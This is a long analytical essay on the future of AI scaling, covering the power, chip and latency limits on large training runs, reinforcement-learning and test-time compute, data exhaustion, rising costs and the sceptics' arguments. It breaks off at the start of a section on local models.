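Epoch AI estimated the power needed for a training run of 2 × 10²⁹ FLOP by scaling up from Llama 3.1 405B, an open-weight model from Meta that took about 4 × 10²⁵ FLOP to train. Meta used 16,000 H100 chips, each needing about 1,700 watts including its share of cooling, networking and other equipment, so the run needed 27 megawatts. The larger run would use 5,000 times as much computation and need 135 gigawatts if nothing else changed, more than a quarter of the average output of all US power stations in 2023. Epoch AI expected chips to do four times as much arithmetic per watt, a switch from 16-bit to 8-bit numbers to double that again, and runs to last three times as long, spreading the work over more days. Together these changes would reduce the requirement to about 6 gigawatts.

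Without such savings, scaling would soon become unaffordable. In *Continued AI Scaling Requires Repeated Efficiency Doublings*, Lu (2026) makes repeated efficiency gains the central condition for further progress. The energy a run needs is its compute divided by the efficiency of its hardware and software, and under a power law each equal improvement takes more compute than the last. Lu's model assumes the same energy supply every year and adds up the compute it provides. With the exponent from the refitted Chinchilla formula, the compute accumulated over ten years would remove about 35% of the reducible loss if efficiency stayed constant, and about 55% if it doubled every two years.

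The power saving from longer runs is doubtful. In *AI in 2030*, Epoch AI cites reports that frontier runs have settled at around two months, slightly less than Llama's 72 days. A developer that trains for most of a year risks losing its lead to a competitor who starts later with better chips and methods. If runs do not get longer, a run of 2 × 10²⁹ FLOP would need about 17 GW. The later forecast is lower, at 10²⁹ FLOP and about 10 GW.

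For comparison, the roughly 300 data centres of Northern Virginia, the largest cluster in the United States, had a combined peak capacity of 5 GW in 2024. A single campus can buy power from a nearby station, but long-term contracts already cover much of what existing stations produce, so a very large site also has to draw on the grid. Epoch AI used a national forecast to estimate how much power a company could use by training across several sites. It expected US data centres to reach 90 GW by 2030, with 60 GW going to ordinary computing. If one company had a third of the remaining 30 GW and used 80% of its share for training, it would have about 8 GW for a single run.

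That supply estimate now looks low. OpenAI internally forecasts that it will have "low double-digit" gigawatts of capacity in 2027, and outside forecasters expect OpenAI and Anthropic to have 5 to 6 GW each by the end of 2026. These figures include power for inference and experiments, so less is available for any one training run. But the companies are acquiring power considerably faster than Epoch AI assumed in 2024, which partly makes up for the shorter runs.

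The chip estimate depends on packaging capacity and the supply of high-bandwidth memory. An AI chip is a package that joins a processor to stacks of this memory, and in 2024 both packaging capacity and memory were scarcer than processors. The two million H100s that analysts expected that year would have taken up only about 5% of the relevant production line at TSMC, the Taiwanese company that makes them. Epoch AI projected that chip production would grow by 30% to 100% a year and that new chips would become 44% faster each year. At those rates, the combined computing power of each year's new chips would be 1.9 to 2.9 times that of the previous year's.

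The actual rate has been in the upper half of that range. According to Epoch AI's dashboard, updated in November 2026, the computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter is growing 2.5 times a year, or doubling every nine months. This is growth in new sales, not in the total stock. A run of 2 × 10²⁹ FLOP would need almost 20 million H100 equivalents, about as many as manufacturers had sold in total by the end of 2025. *AI in 2030* projects a worldwide stock of 600 million by 2030, and such a run would use about 3% of them. Chip supply is therefore unlikely to prevent a run of this size unless sales growth slows sharply.

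Latency is different, because buying more chips does not remove it. In each training step, a model's layers have to do their work in order, and if many chips share a layer they must exchange results before the next layer can start. Epoch AI's *Data Movement Bottlenecks to Large-Scale Model Training* gives a simple version of the limit. A model with N parameters and 20N training tokens, processed in batches of B tokens, one batch per step, needs 20N/B steps. Suppose each layer requires two exchanges on the way forward through the model and two on the way back, with a delay of t for each. If there are n layers and the run has to finish within time T, then:

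(20N / B) × 4nt ≤ T, and therefore N ≤ TB / (80nt)

A three-month training run with batches of 4 million tokens, 120 layers and a delay of 9 microseconds could produce a model with at most about 400 trillion parameters. Training it would take about 2 × 10³¹ FLOP, a hundred times as much as the run in the 2024 forecast, so the absolute limit is far off.

Efficiency starts to fall much earlier. In a three-month run of more than about 2 × 10²⁸ FLOP, the hardware would spend more time moving data than doing arithmetic, and chips would increasingly sit idle. That is a tenth of the size that Epoch AI called feasible in the same year. Larger batches would help, because the run would then need fewer steps. But beyond a "critical batch size", extra tokens in a batch add little to what the model learns from each step. Epoch AI cites an estimate by Zhang and colleagues of how quickly batches can grow.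 If it is right, efficiency would not start to fall until about 3 × 10³⁰ FLOP, and latency would hardly matter this decade. Epoch AI suspects that the leading companies have better, unpublished estimates.

### The 2024 forecast and the present trend

Epoch AI's forecast was also a simple extrapolation. The largest runs in 2024 used about 5 × 10²⁵ FLOP, and fourfold annual growth for six years gives 2 × 10²⁹. Its dashboard now puts growth since 2020 at fivefold a year, which would give about 8 × 10²⁹ from the same starting point. By the power calculation above, a run of that size would need about 22 GW if it lasted seven months. If it lasted a little over two months, it would need about 66 GW, well above the highest estimate in the table. A run of 2 × 10²⁹ FLOP by 2030 therefore seems attainable, but the current growth rate will be hard to sustain until then.

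The supply of chips also limits how long training runs can keep growing at their current rate. If training runs grow fivefold a year and the supply of computing power grows 2.5-fold, the largest run's share of that supply doubles each year. *AI in 2030* estimates that a frontier run uses about 2.5% of the world's installed capacity while it is in progress. At that rate, the share would reach 80% in five years. Longer runs and lower-precision arithmetic could only delay this limit.

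The companies have more room to grow, at least for now. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI and Anthropic together used 15–20% of the AI computing power in operation at the end of 2025. If they started from 20% and quadrupled their compute every year while the world's stock tripled, they would have about 80% of it within five years. After that they could grow only as fast as the chip industry. Epoch AI does not expect progress to stop then, because even constant spending on chips adds to the stock for years, and developers can keep training new models with the compute they have.

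For the strongest current models, the fivefold trend is largely an assumption. Epoch AI acknowledged in May 2026 that it had limited data on closed frontier models after early 2025. If the trend holds through late 2026, the largest training run by then would use about 2 × 10²⁷ FLOP. The hardware for a run of that size exists. Colossus 2, with the equivalent of 1.5 million H100s, could do about 5 × 10²⁷ FLOP in a hundred days if its chips ran at 40% of their 16-bit peak. But a site's capacity is only an upper limit on the training done there, and much of it may go to inference or to smaller models.

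### Reinforcement learning

Reinforcement learning gives developers a second way to turn compute into capability. It takes a lot of compute, because the model generates many attempts at each problem, but relatively little human-made data. *AI in 2030* estimates that DeepSeek R1, a reasoning model from a Chinese developer, generated trillions of tokens of attempts from tens of millions of tokens of human-made problems.

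For years there was no equivalent of the pretraining laws to say what more RL would buy. Khatri and colleagues (2025), in *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs*, set out to find one, using more than 400,000 GPU-hours (hours of work by one chip). They varied common design choices one at a time and fitted a curve to the results. *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training*, a survey of the field, gives the formula:

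r = r₀ + (A − r₀) / (1 + (C_mid / C)^B)

Here r is the average reward. For tasks graded right or wrong, this is the share of attempts that succeed. It starts at r₀ and approaches a ceiling, A, as RL compute, C, increases. C_mid is the compute at which the model has made half of its total gain, and B determines how steeply the curve rises.

Suppose a model starts out solving 20% of a set of problems, its ceiling is 60% and B is 1. It will solve 24% after a tenth of C_mid, 40% at C_mid, 56% at ten times C_mid and just under 60% at a hundred times C_mid. The last tenfold increase in compute adds only about three points. Once the model is close to its ceiling, the remaining gap shrinks as a power of compute, much as the reducible loss does in pretraining. But a model at its RL ceiling can still fail at problems that have good answers, whereas the loss floor in pretraining may come from text that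 no model could predict.

Khatri and colleagues fitted the curve to the early part of a run, extrapolated, and then continued training the 8-billion-parameter model to 100,000 GPU-hours. The results stayed close to the extrapolation. Scores on problems from AIME, a mathematics competition outside the training data, also rose consistently.

For central training, the effect of model size matters most. A larger mixture-of-experts model overtook the 8-billion-parameter model with a sixth of the RL compute, and it had a higher ceiling. Letting the model write longer answers and using larger batches also raised the ceiling, but slowed progress at first. On this evidence, RL increases the value of a large pretrained model. A developer that kept adding RL to the same small model would get smaller and smaller gains for the same spending.

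The study is small by frontier standards. Its longest run used about 10²³ FLOP, a fifth of Chinchilla's training compute, if its chips were comparable to H100s and ran at a third of their peak. Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, said in 2025 that developers may soon spend as much on the later stages of training as on pretraining, according to Epoch AI. Nobody outside the companies knows whether the same curve holds at that scale, or how far a developer can raise the ceiling by adding new kinds of problems.

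### More compute for each answer

A developer can also spend compute after training, known as test-time compute, by letting a model reason for longer or make several attempts. If the attempts are independent and a reliable check can pick out a correct answer, a model that succeeds 5% of the time has a 40% chance of finding at least one correct answer in ten attempts and a 99% chance in a hundred. If it succeeds only once in ten thousand attempts, its chance in a hundred is just 1%. Test-time compute therefore helps most with problems the model can already sometimes solve, and better training increases the number of such problems.

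Longer reasoning is harder to describe with a formula. In its 2024 forecast, Epoch AI used a rough estimate from its earlier work that having a model reason step by step made each answer about ten times as expensive and improved it about as much as using ten times the training compute. This estimate predates reasoning models and may be quite wrong for models trained specifically to reason.

Epoch AI argues that the exchange rate between training and inference compute gives developers a reason to keep paying for larger training runs, although some people conclude from it that they will stop. Suppose a company uses 1 unit of compute to train a model and 100 to run it for customers. If it trained with 10 units instead, the better model would need only 10 units to give answers of the same quality, and the total would fall from 101 units to 20. As long as the exchange rate holds, a company with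 many users does best by using similar amounts of compute for training and inference. Reported budgets fit this loosely, with inference taking 60–80% of compute at large developers.

The argument applies to a company that pays for both training and inference. The developer of an open-weight model pays only for training, while its users pay to run it. Inference also does not have to happen near the training cluster, because separate attempts at a problem do not need a fast connection between them. Test-time compute is therefore a reason to keep building better models, but it does not tie computing to one place as pretraining does.

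### Experiments and AI-assisted research

Developers also use a great deal of compute to find out what to train. Epoch AI's *Top 10 data insights and gradient updates of 2025* reports that most of OpenAI's compute in 2024 went to experiments, not to inference or final training runs. Epoch AI later compared OpenAI with two much smaller Chinese developers, MiniMax and Z.ai, and found that final runs were a small share of research and development spending on compute at all three.

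These estimates have weaknesses. For OpenAI, Epoch AI combined press reports of the company's total compute costs with its own estimates of what each released model cost to train. It attributed the remainder to experiments, which presumably includes large models that OpenAI trained but never released. The figures also measure spending rather than FLOP. Chips stand idle more often during experiments, because jobs fail or researchers are looking for a bug, so the final runs' share of the FLOP is larger than their share of the spending. OpenAI in 2024 may not be typical either. For AI as a whole, Epoch AI estimates that power demand divides roughly equally between training, experiments and inference.

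Experiments take so much compute because a method that helps a small model may do nothing for a large one. A developer has to test the method at several sizes and fit a curve before starting a large run. The mistaken advice in the first scaling laws shows how easily results from small models can mislead. The RL study shows the same use of compute on a smaller scale, since its longest run used 100,000 GPU-hours, at most a quarter of the total.

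This favours organisations with a lot of compute, but the compute doesn't necessarily have to be in one enormous data centre. Many experiments are small and independent, so a company could run them at different sites. Only tests close to full size need a large, tightly connected cluster.

Developers can sometimes compete despite a shortage of compute. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* notes that Anthropic spent over ten times as much on compute in 2025 as MiniMax and Zhipu AI (the company behind Z.ai) combined, but that developers with little compute can make up part of the difference by using it more efficiently. DeepSeek came close to OpenAI on some benchmarks with a fraction of the training compute. A company catching up may also need fewer experiments, because the leaders have already shown which research directions work.

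AI systems that help with research could widen the gap. Suppose a research project takes ten weeks, of which researchers spend five writing code and analysing results and five waiting for experiments. If AI does the first part ten times as fast, the project still takes five and a half weeks. Almost all of that time is spent waiting for experiments, and the obvious way to shorten the wait is to use more chips. The AI systems doing the research need compute too, and the company that trained the best model can use it before anyone else can. METR estimates that AI assistance accounts for most of the recent speed-up at Anthropic, which suggests that this has begun.

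However, if AI researchers became good at predicting results from very small experiments, or found much more efficient training methods, a given level of capability would require less compute and more organisations could reach it. *AI in 2030* assumes that new methods and compute complement each other, so that both have to grow. But Epoch AI finds it hard to rule out a feedback loop in which automated research improves AI much faster than the growth in compute would suggest. Even then, the first company to start such a loop would probably have a large stock of chips.

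### Which input produced the gains

The weakest premise is that compute has driven the improvement in models. Developers have changed so much at once that nobody can tell from a rising score what caused it, as with the 2024 acceleration in the ECI. For example, training datasets have grown 2.7-fold a year while training compute has also grown, so either would correlate closely with the ECI over time.

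Comparing models gives limited evidence that larger training runs produce gains. Epoch AI cites an estimate that differences in training compute account for 45% of the variation in GPQA scores. Compute may not cause all of that 45%, since companies that can afford large runs can usually also afford better data and more researchers.

Patel and Han found that training methods improved 44-fold over six years, or about 1.9-fold a year. If compute grew fivefold a year over the same period, scale would account for roughly 70% of the progress in pretraining and better methods for 30%, in logarithmic terms. But their experiments were tiny, and the calculation leaves out RL and test-time compute. ECI rose 27 points between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2 while the loss of OpenAI's base models barely changed, which suggests that RL and test-time compute can matter more than pretraining for years at a time.

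Owning compute is not enough. SpaceXAI has the largest known data centre by computing capacity, but Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* reports that its parent company, SpaceX, now rents some of its capacity to customers including Anthropic and Google.

Epoch AI argues that the most important new methods are those that let developers use more compute. Its main example is reasoning models. Many researchers had expected that models would need a better way to use inference compute, and RL for reasoning succeeded only after pretrained models had become large enough. A sceptic can describe the same events as a breakthrough in method that raised scores without a larger pretraining run. Both accounts fit the public data, but they differ over what would have happened if developers had tried the same RL on much smaller models, or had kept scaling without it. Epoch AI concedes that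 such breakthroughs are hard to predict from existing trends.

The next few years may provide a better test. If the largest developers can no longer increase their compute faster than the supply of chips grows, the inputs will stop rising at the same pace. A matching slowdown in capabilities would be strong evidence that compute was the limiting factor. If capabilities kept improving at the old rate, better methods would have contributed more to the gains than the scaling argument allows.

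## The case that returns to scale are running down

People who expect less from scaling usually give one or more of four reasons. Under the scaling laws, each equal improvement takes several times as much compute as the last. Developers may run out of text to train on. Companies can't increase their spending several-fold every year forever, or build ever larger data centres as quickly as small ones. And some researchers think that models of the present kind will never be able to do certain things, however large they get. These arguments often appear together, but they imply different outcomes, and some have much better evidence than others.

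### Each gain costs a multiple of the last

The philosopher Toby Ord makes the mathematical argument in *The Scaling Paradox* (2025), published by the research organisation Forethought. He starts from OpenAI's 2020 law that loss is inversely proportional to compute raised to the power 0.050. If accuracy is defined as one divided by loss, the compute required grows as the twentieth power of accuracy, so doubling accuracy takes 2²⁰, or about a million, times as much compute. Computer scientists rarely consider a problem tractable if the resources it requires grow even as the tenth power of the goal. Ord adds that better methods reduce the compute needed at every point on the curve but don't change how steeply it rises.

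The million-fold figure depends on a scaling law with no irreducible loss. In the refitted Chinchilla formula, most of Chinchilla's loss is irreducible, so no amount of compute could halve the total, but halving the reducible part takes only about 50 times the compute. In an interview with 80,000 Hours, a careers organisation, Ord applied the million-fold figure to "the amount of this error that's remaining", which is far too pessimistic if the Chinchilla formula is right.

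Ord accepts that scaling has worked. GPT-3 and GPT-4 each took about 70 times as much compute as the model before, and each was obviously better. Companies could afford this because they started from a low base and hoped for enormous benefits. If revenue rises steeply with quality, scaling can still be a good investment despite a poor technical return. Gwern, in *Scaling 'Diminishing Returns'*, argues that claims of diminishing returns are informative only if they mean that results are worse than the known power laws predict.

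Ord's *How Well Does Reinforcement Learning Scale?* (November 2025) compares two charts that OpenAI published for o1, its first reasoning model, showing accuracy on problems from the AIME mathematics competition. Accuracy rose from about 20% to 80% with a hundred times as much inference compute, but only from about 33% to 66% with a hundred times as much reinforcement learning (RL) compute. At that rate, going from 20% to 80% would take a 10,000-fold increase in RL compute. A later chart for o3, the next model, shows a roughly similar rate, with accuracy rising from 26% to 88% over a 10,000-fold increase.

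These gains were cheap at first because developers used so little RL. If RL adds 1% to the cost of pretraining, ten times as much RL raises the total bill by only about 9%. Once RL costs as much as pretraining, the next tenfold increase multiplies the total by 5.5. A chart from xAI suggested that Grok 4 had reached this point in July 2025. Ord expected one or two more affordable jumps, after which further gains would have to come mainly from longer reasoning, which the developer pays for with every answer.

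He also estimates that an improvement as large as a new GPT generation would take a million times as much RL compute. This figure combines several rough conversion rates, and the charts cover few models and mostly one kind of problem. Khatri and colleagues found that a larger base model raises the performance ceiling for RL, so a developer can get more from RL by pretraining a larger model. There is good evidence that the RL gains that take the least compute are nearly used up, but much weaker evidence that the gains from RL as a whole are.

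By February 2026, Ord had settled on a fairly moderate forecast. In an online discussion, *The Scaling Series Discussion Thread* (Tremlett and Ord, 2026), he expected scaling to contribute about half as much to progress as it had since 2020, with "appreciable slowing in 2027+". He did not expect companies to stop scaling, and he said a new use for compute might take over when the current ones run out. He also warned that RL works best where software can check the answer, so benchmarks may overstate progress at other kinds of work.

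### A lead that shrinks

Diminishing returns affect the leader first. Gundlach, Lynch and Thompson (2025), in *Meek Models Shall Inherit the Earth*, conclude that "meek" models, which developers train on a small fixed budget, will eventually come close to the best models in existence. They begin with a version of the Chinchilla law, where C is training compute in FLOP:

L = 1070 × C^−0.155 + 1.7

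Two developers each start with $1,000, enough for about 10²⁰ FLOP. Every year, better hardware gives both of them 1.4 times as much computing per dollar, and better methods make each FLOP worth 2.8 times as much. The small developer's effective compute therefore grows 3.92-fold a year, even though it never spends more. The large developer also multiplies its spending by 3.57 every year, so its effective compute grows 14-fold. After t years, the gap between their losses is:

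ΔL = 1070 × (3.92^t × 10²⁰)^−0.155 − 1070 × (14^t × 10²⁰)^−0.155

The small developer removes about 19% of its remaining reducible loss each year and the large one about 34%. The gap widens at first because the large developer improves faster, then narrows because the large developer has little reducible loss left to remove while the small one still has plenty. With these constants, the gap is widest after 3.3 years, whatever the starting budget. The table gives the formula's results.

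| Years | Large developer's compute advantage | Small developer's reducible loss | Large developer's reducible loss | Gap | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | none | 0.850 | 0.850 | 0 | 1 |
| 3 | 45 times | 0.450 | 0.249 | 0.201 | 1.8 |
| 10 | 340,000 times | 0.102 | 0.014 | 0.088 | 7 |
| 20 | 110 billion times | 0.012 | 0.0002 | 0.012 | 52 |

After ten years, the large developer has 340,000 times as much compute but a smaller lead than it had after three years. When the lead peaks depends heavily on the exponent. With an exponent close to OpenAI's from 2020, the lead would peak after about ten years.

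This result holds only if both developers train their models to predict text from the same fixed source. Loss on that text has a minimum, which the large developer approaches first. If the large developer instead trained its model on new kinds of task, the two would no longer be approaching the same limit. Gundlach and colleagues say they are uncertain whether their model applies to RL and synthetic data, which developers now rely on heavily to improve their AI systems. They also assume that both developers get every new method, although companies keep many of their methods secret.

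An ideal observer, who can see the probabilities two models assign, needs little text to detect even a small gap in loss. Gundlach and colleagues calculate that identifying the better predictor with a 5% risk of error takes 2.65 divided by the gap, in tokens. The observer would need about 13 tokens after three years and about 220, or a paragraph or two, after twenty.

Long tasks are a harder test of the theory. The same research group took this up in *Two AI Metrics Diverged* (Fogelson, Brown and colleagues, 2026). Suppose a task consists of n steps, all of which must succeed, and the model fails at each with probability ε. The longest task it can complete with probability q is then approximately:

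n = −ln(q) / ε

A model that fails at 1% of steps has an even chance of completing a task of about 69 steps, and one that fails at 0.1% has the same chance with about 690. If the failure rate is proportional to reducible loss, the last column of the table also gives the ratio between the lengths of task the two models can complete. Between the third year and the twentieth, the gap in loss shrinks from 0.201 to 0.012, but the tasks the large developer's model can handle go from 1.8 times as long as the other model's to 52 times as long.

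Mistakes do less damage in real tasks, because a model can notice and correct them. Ord once proposed that AI agents fail at a constant rate, but he is now fairly convinced by Gus Hamilton's analysis, in which the risk of failure declines as a task goes on. The exact ratios are therefore unreliable, but the general point still holds.

Fogelson and colleagues prove that the gap between large and small developers always disappears eventually on a measure with an upper limit. When a measure has no limit and grows reasonably regularly, the gap disappears only if the measure grows more slowly than the logarithm of the logarithm of compute. Success at one-hour tasks can't exceed 100%, so small developers eventually catch up, but the length of task a model can complete has no upper limit. Chess has both kinds of measure. Extra compute no longer matters against people, because a cheap phone can now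 beat the world champion, but it can still help one chess program beat another. Fogelson and colleagues expect small developers to catch up in some fields and large ones to keep their lead in others.

### Running out of text

Under the Chinchilla rule, a developer with four times the compute needs twice as much text. The supply of text grows far more slowly, by about 3% a year according to *Pre-training under infinite compute* (Kim, Kotha and colleagues, 2025).

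*Will we run out of data?* (Villalobos, Ho and colleagues, 2022) estimates when demand for training data will catch up with supply, though the forecast has since been revised. It puts the indexed web, the part that search engines cover, at about 510 trillion tokens, with a range of 130 to 2,100 trillion. Much of that text is too poor to be useful, but a model can learn from good text more than once, and allowing for both gives an effective stock of about 400 trillion tokens. The largest datasets at the time had around 10 trillion tokens and were growing 2.4-fold a year. If that continued, a single training run would use the whole stock between 2026 and 2032, with a median of 2028.

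Such a run would take about 5 × 10²⁸ FLOP. By the same rule, the run of 2 × 10²⁹ FLOP that Epoch AI considered possible by 2030 would need about 820 trillion tokens, twice the effective stock. Developers that train smaller models on extra text, as Google did with Gemma 3, would reach the limit with less compute.

Even so, loss could fall a long way before the web's text ran out. By the refitted Chinchilla formula, a model trained on 400 trillion tokens, with parameters to match, would have a reducible loss of about 0.021, compared with 0.157 for Chinchilla. A larger model trained on the same text could remove up to about half of that remaining loss. The formula comes from much smaller models, so these values are only a rough guide, but they suggest that using up the web's text would not by itself have stopped progress at the level of today's models.

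Developers could repeat their data, although the forecast already allows for this. *Scaling Laws for Mixture Pretraining Under Data Constraints* (2026) cites earlier research in which up to about four passes over the same text did almost no harm, and the benefits ended at around 40. Kim and colleagues trained models on only 200 million tokens and found that further passes eventually made them worse. They improved the results by penalising large parameter values about 30 times as strongly as usual, and by training several models separately and averaging their predictions. They estimate that, with unlimited compute, these changes could match the standard recipe with about a fifth of the data. The largest training sets are tens of thousands of times bigger than theirs, so it is unclear how much of this gain would remain for frontier models.

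Another option is to have a model rewrite existing documents, for example as tutorials or lists of questions and answers. *Bridging Compute- and Data-Optimal Pretraining* (2026) cites a study in which rephrased web pages made pretraining about three times as fast. One worry is that a model trained on rewritten text can't become better than the model that wrote it. Roberts, Ahmed and colleagues (2026), in *Rewriting Scaling Laws for Synthetic Data with Compute and Data Constraints*, tested this with 5 billion tokens of web text. They trained a model on the text, had it rewrite the same text, then trained a new model of the same size on a mixture of originals and rewrites. At every size up to 3 billion parameters, the new model did better than the best one trained on the originals alone. The rewriter had seen no other text, so the mixture must have helped the new model learn more from the same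 material.

In a larger experiment, Roberts and colleagues trained a model on data that was 32% rewrites. The model predicted 10 of 16 kinds of text better than the rewriter did, with about a tenth of the rewriter's training compute. The rewriter was still slightly better on average and much better at code, which had been a larger part of its own training data. A model can therefore surpass the rewriter on some kinds of text, but the experiment doesn't show that developers can repeat the process indefinitely. Other researchers have found that text becomes more uniform when each generation of models learns from the last.

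Other sources of text are less promising. Villalobos and colleagues calculate that ten million people typing all day would produce 70 trillion words a year, at a cost of hundreds of billions of dollars. Training on all the text in social media and private messages would delay the shortage by only about a year and a half, and would seriously violate privacy. The researchers still think that synthetic data, other kinds of data and more efficient learning will probably overcome the limit together.

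### Larger bills and longer waits

Even with enough data, training compute can't keep growing at its present rate unless spending keeps growing too. Vladimir Nesov's *Slowdown After 2028* estimates that the computing power of the largest training systems is growing about 3.55-fold a year, while the computing power a dollar buys grows only about 1.4-fold. To sustain that pace, spending has to grow about 2.5-fold a year.

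Nesov estimates that a system with 100,000 H100 chips costs $4–5 billion. The data centre in Abilene, Texas, that OpenAI uses was due to have 400,000 to 500,000 newer chips in 2026. At his price of about $4 million for a rack of 72, these would cost $22–28 billion. If the cost kept growing 2.5-fold a year, a single system would cost about $1 trillion by 2030. Once spending levels off, compute can grow only as fast as hardware gets cheaper. A tenfold increase in compute would then take nearly seven years instead of less than two.

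Progress would slow by less than this suggests, because methods would presumably continue to improve. Patel and Han's results imply that better methods and data had the same effect each year as multiplying compute by about 1.9. Combining this with Nesov's figures, we get effective compute growing 2.7-fold a year after the slowdown, compared with 6.7-fold before it. In logarithmic terms, that is about half the earlier pace. Growth could be slower still if researchers need more and more compute to find better methods.

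Construction time may slow scaling before a lack of money does. Epoch AI, whose forecasts provide much of the case for continued scaling, has also argued that longer lead times will slow the growth of compute. A company that quadruples its largest site every year has to commit to a site four times as large as its current one if building takes one year, and 64 times as large if building takes three. In the second case, it has to commit before it knows what the sizes in between can achieve, and investors may reasonably refuse to fund it.

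So far there is little sign of this in OpenAI's power capacity or in chip sales, which have kept growing quickly. OpenAI has published charts in which its compute and revenue each triple annually, and argues that more compute leads to better models, which bring in more revenue. Ord is sceptical, because loss improves so slowly with compute that it would be surprising for revenue to rise in exact proportion. He thinks it more likely that revenue determines how much compute OpenAI can afford. In either case, spending could keep growing, but only as long as customers pay several times more each year.

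### What scale may not deliver

Critics of the method itself disagree about what is missing. Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI and once a leading proponent of scaling, makes the mildest criticism. He told Reuters that "now we're back in the age of wonder and discovery once again" and that "scaling the right thing" mattered more than ever. He was calling for new ideas about what to scale, and the RL that followed could count as one. *Is AI progress slowing down?*, which quotes him, considers it premature to declare model scaling dead.

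Yann LeCun, formerly Meta's chief AI scientist, goes further and argues that a language model can't reach human-level intelligence because it learns too little from text about the physical world or the consequences of actions. He favours systems that learn from video and other sensory data. New results in mathematics don't rebut this objection, because mathematics can be done entirely in symbols. Better evidence against it would be a language model that learned to handle unfamiliar physical situations about as quickly as a person does.

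The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus has long argued that some important abilities may not improve with scale. In an early post, he gives the example of understanding implied meaning. When someone invited to a party replies that they have an exam in the morning, the listener has to work out that the answer is no. He also cites a manuscript estimating that mastering Big Bench, a large collection of tests, through scale alone would use more than a quarter of the electricity the United States consumed in 2022. The estimate assumes that methods stay the same, so it is a useful warning about relying on scale alone but a poor forecast for an industry that improves its methods every year.

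Sara Hooker, who formerly led a research laboratory at the AI company Cohere, questions the connection between model size and performance. Governments were using training compute to decide which models to regulate, so she examined whether bigger is always better in *On the Limitations of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy* (Hooker, 2024). Her later essay *On the Slow Death of Scaling* calls the relationship between compute and performance uncertain and fast-changing. *The Most Expensive Assumption in AI* (Dubach, 2026) summarises her main examples. Llama 3 8B outperforms Falcon 180B, and Aya 23 8B outperforms BLOOM 176B with 4.5% as many parameters. Hooker found the same tendency across two years of entries on a public leaderboard of open models.

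These comparisons show that parameter count is a poor guide to ability, but the smaller models took more compute to train than their size suggests. Llama 3 8B has about a twentieth of Falcon's parameters, but Meta trained it on 15 trillion tokens, whereas Falcon's developers used 3.5 trillion. By the usual formula, Llama's training took about a fifth of Falcon's compute. Better data and methods could explain why it needed less. The examples also compare a newer small model with an older large one. The 70-billion-parameter version of Llama 3, which Meta trained at the same time, performed better than the 8-billion one.

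Hooker is right that a larger budget doesn't guarantee a better model, but that doesn't mean large data centres will lose their value. Ord notes that people learn without reading the entire internet, which means much more efficient ways of learning must exist. If someone finds one, companies could apply it immediately with all the compute they already have.

### GPT-4.5 and what followed

The sceptics' best evidence came in February 2025, when OpenAI released GPT-4.5. Ord estimates that it used about ten times as much pretraining compute as its predecessor. OpenAI's reasoning models already did better at mathematics and science, and GPT-4.5 was expensive to run. OpenAI withdrew it from its API within months. Pretraining seemed to many people to have reached its limit.

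Epoch AI's comparison with GPT-4o does not support such a strong conclusion. The model was disappointing mainly because reasoning offered larger gains for less money. Six months later, GPT-5 scored far higher on the ECI, and Epoch AI estimated that OpenAI had used less compute to train it. This is evidence against the idea that each advance needs a larger training run, but it also means that AI was still improving quickly.

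In November 2025, Ord wrote that pretraining scaling "had stalled". OpenAI's perplexity figures are broadly consistent with this for that period, but they also show the steep fall in loss that began in February 2026. Ord had suggested that same month that developers would return to pretraining for whatever further gains it offered, though he expected these to be limited. The ECI also kept rising, and one of OpenAI's new models began to solve open mathematical problems.

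These results are strong evidence against the claim that AI had reached a plateau in 2025. They are weaker evidence against diminishing returns, because OpenAI has not disclosed how much compute the new models took. If each improvement required many times more compute than the last, the results would be consistent with Ord's mathematics, and each new improvement would be harder to afford.

### A halt, a slowdown or a smaller lead

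A shortage of text could halt only pretraining on human writing, and only if synthetic data and more efficient learning both fail. LeCun's argument also implies that language models will stop short of human-level intelligence. But it includes no date and is compatible with a great deal of progress first, so several more years of strong gains would not disprove it.

Ord's analyses and the limits on money and construction imply a slowdown. Ord expects it to become noticeable from 2027 and Nesov after 2028, so progress in 2026 doesn't refute either forecast. Sutskever and Hooker make no firm prediction about the overall pace, but they think it will depend more on new ideas and less on the size of the largest training run.

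*Meek Models* predicts that the largest developer's lead will shrink but not disappear. In the paper's model, the largest developer never stops improving, and smaller ones come close to it only where performance has an upper limit. The largest developer could remain far ahead on tasks that require an AI system to work unsupervised for weeks.

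## The case that capability will move to personal devices

Most people ask AI systems for help with tasks such as rewriting an email, explaining a form or suggesting a recipe, and few ask for weeks of unsupervised work. A model doesn't have to be the best available to do these everyday tasks well. People who expect AI to move to phones, laptops and gaming cards start from this observation and add that small models are improving quickly, so a personal device can handle more requests every year.

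Running a model locally also has advantages that remain even when data-centre models are better. A local model can summarise medical records or a confidential contract without sending them to a company, and it works on a plane or wherever the internet is poor. It also avoids per-query fees, but this saves money mainly for people who already own the hardware or use AI very heavily. Epoch AI put the price of an RTX 5090 gaming card at just under $2,500 in 2025. *Intelligence per Watt* (Saad-Falcon, Narayan and colleagues, 2025) lists an online price of $0.45 per million output tokens for Qwen3-32B, an open-weight model that fits on such a card. At that rate, $2,500 buys about 5.6 billion tokens. Someone who generated 100,000 tokens a day would take about 150 years to use them, and someone who ran an AI agent almost all day, generating 5 million tokens, would take about three. Electricity and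 input tokens would change these figures somewhat.

### Mainframes and personal computers

Saad-Falcon and colleagues compare the present situation in AI with the move from shared mainframes to personal computers. Between 1946 and 2009, the amount of computing a machine could do per unit of energy doubled about every year and a half, or 42 times in all. Personal computers took over much of the work once they could meet people's needs on the power available to a desktop, without having to overtake mainframes. By analogy, to take over work from data centres, a laptop model only has to be good enough for most requests.

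The analogy with mainframes depends on people's standard for "good enough" staying roughly the same. A faster mainframe would not have made a small firm's accounts more correct, but a better AI model may find a software bug or a legal problem that a weaker one misses. People also give models harder work as the models improve. Email, file storage and much office software later moved back to data centres because fast connections made this convenient, even though laptops had become far more powerful than the old mainframes.

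The two trends are also in different quantities. "Intelligence per watt", the measure in the study's title, is a model's accuracy divided by the power it uses. It rose 5.3-fold between 2023 and 2025, mostly because accuracy rose 3.1-fold, from 23.2% to 71.3%. Accuracy on the same questions can rise only another 1.4-fold before it reaches 100%, whereas computing per unit of energy had no comparable ceiling during the decades covered by the mainframe comparison.

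### What local models can answer

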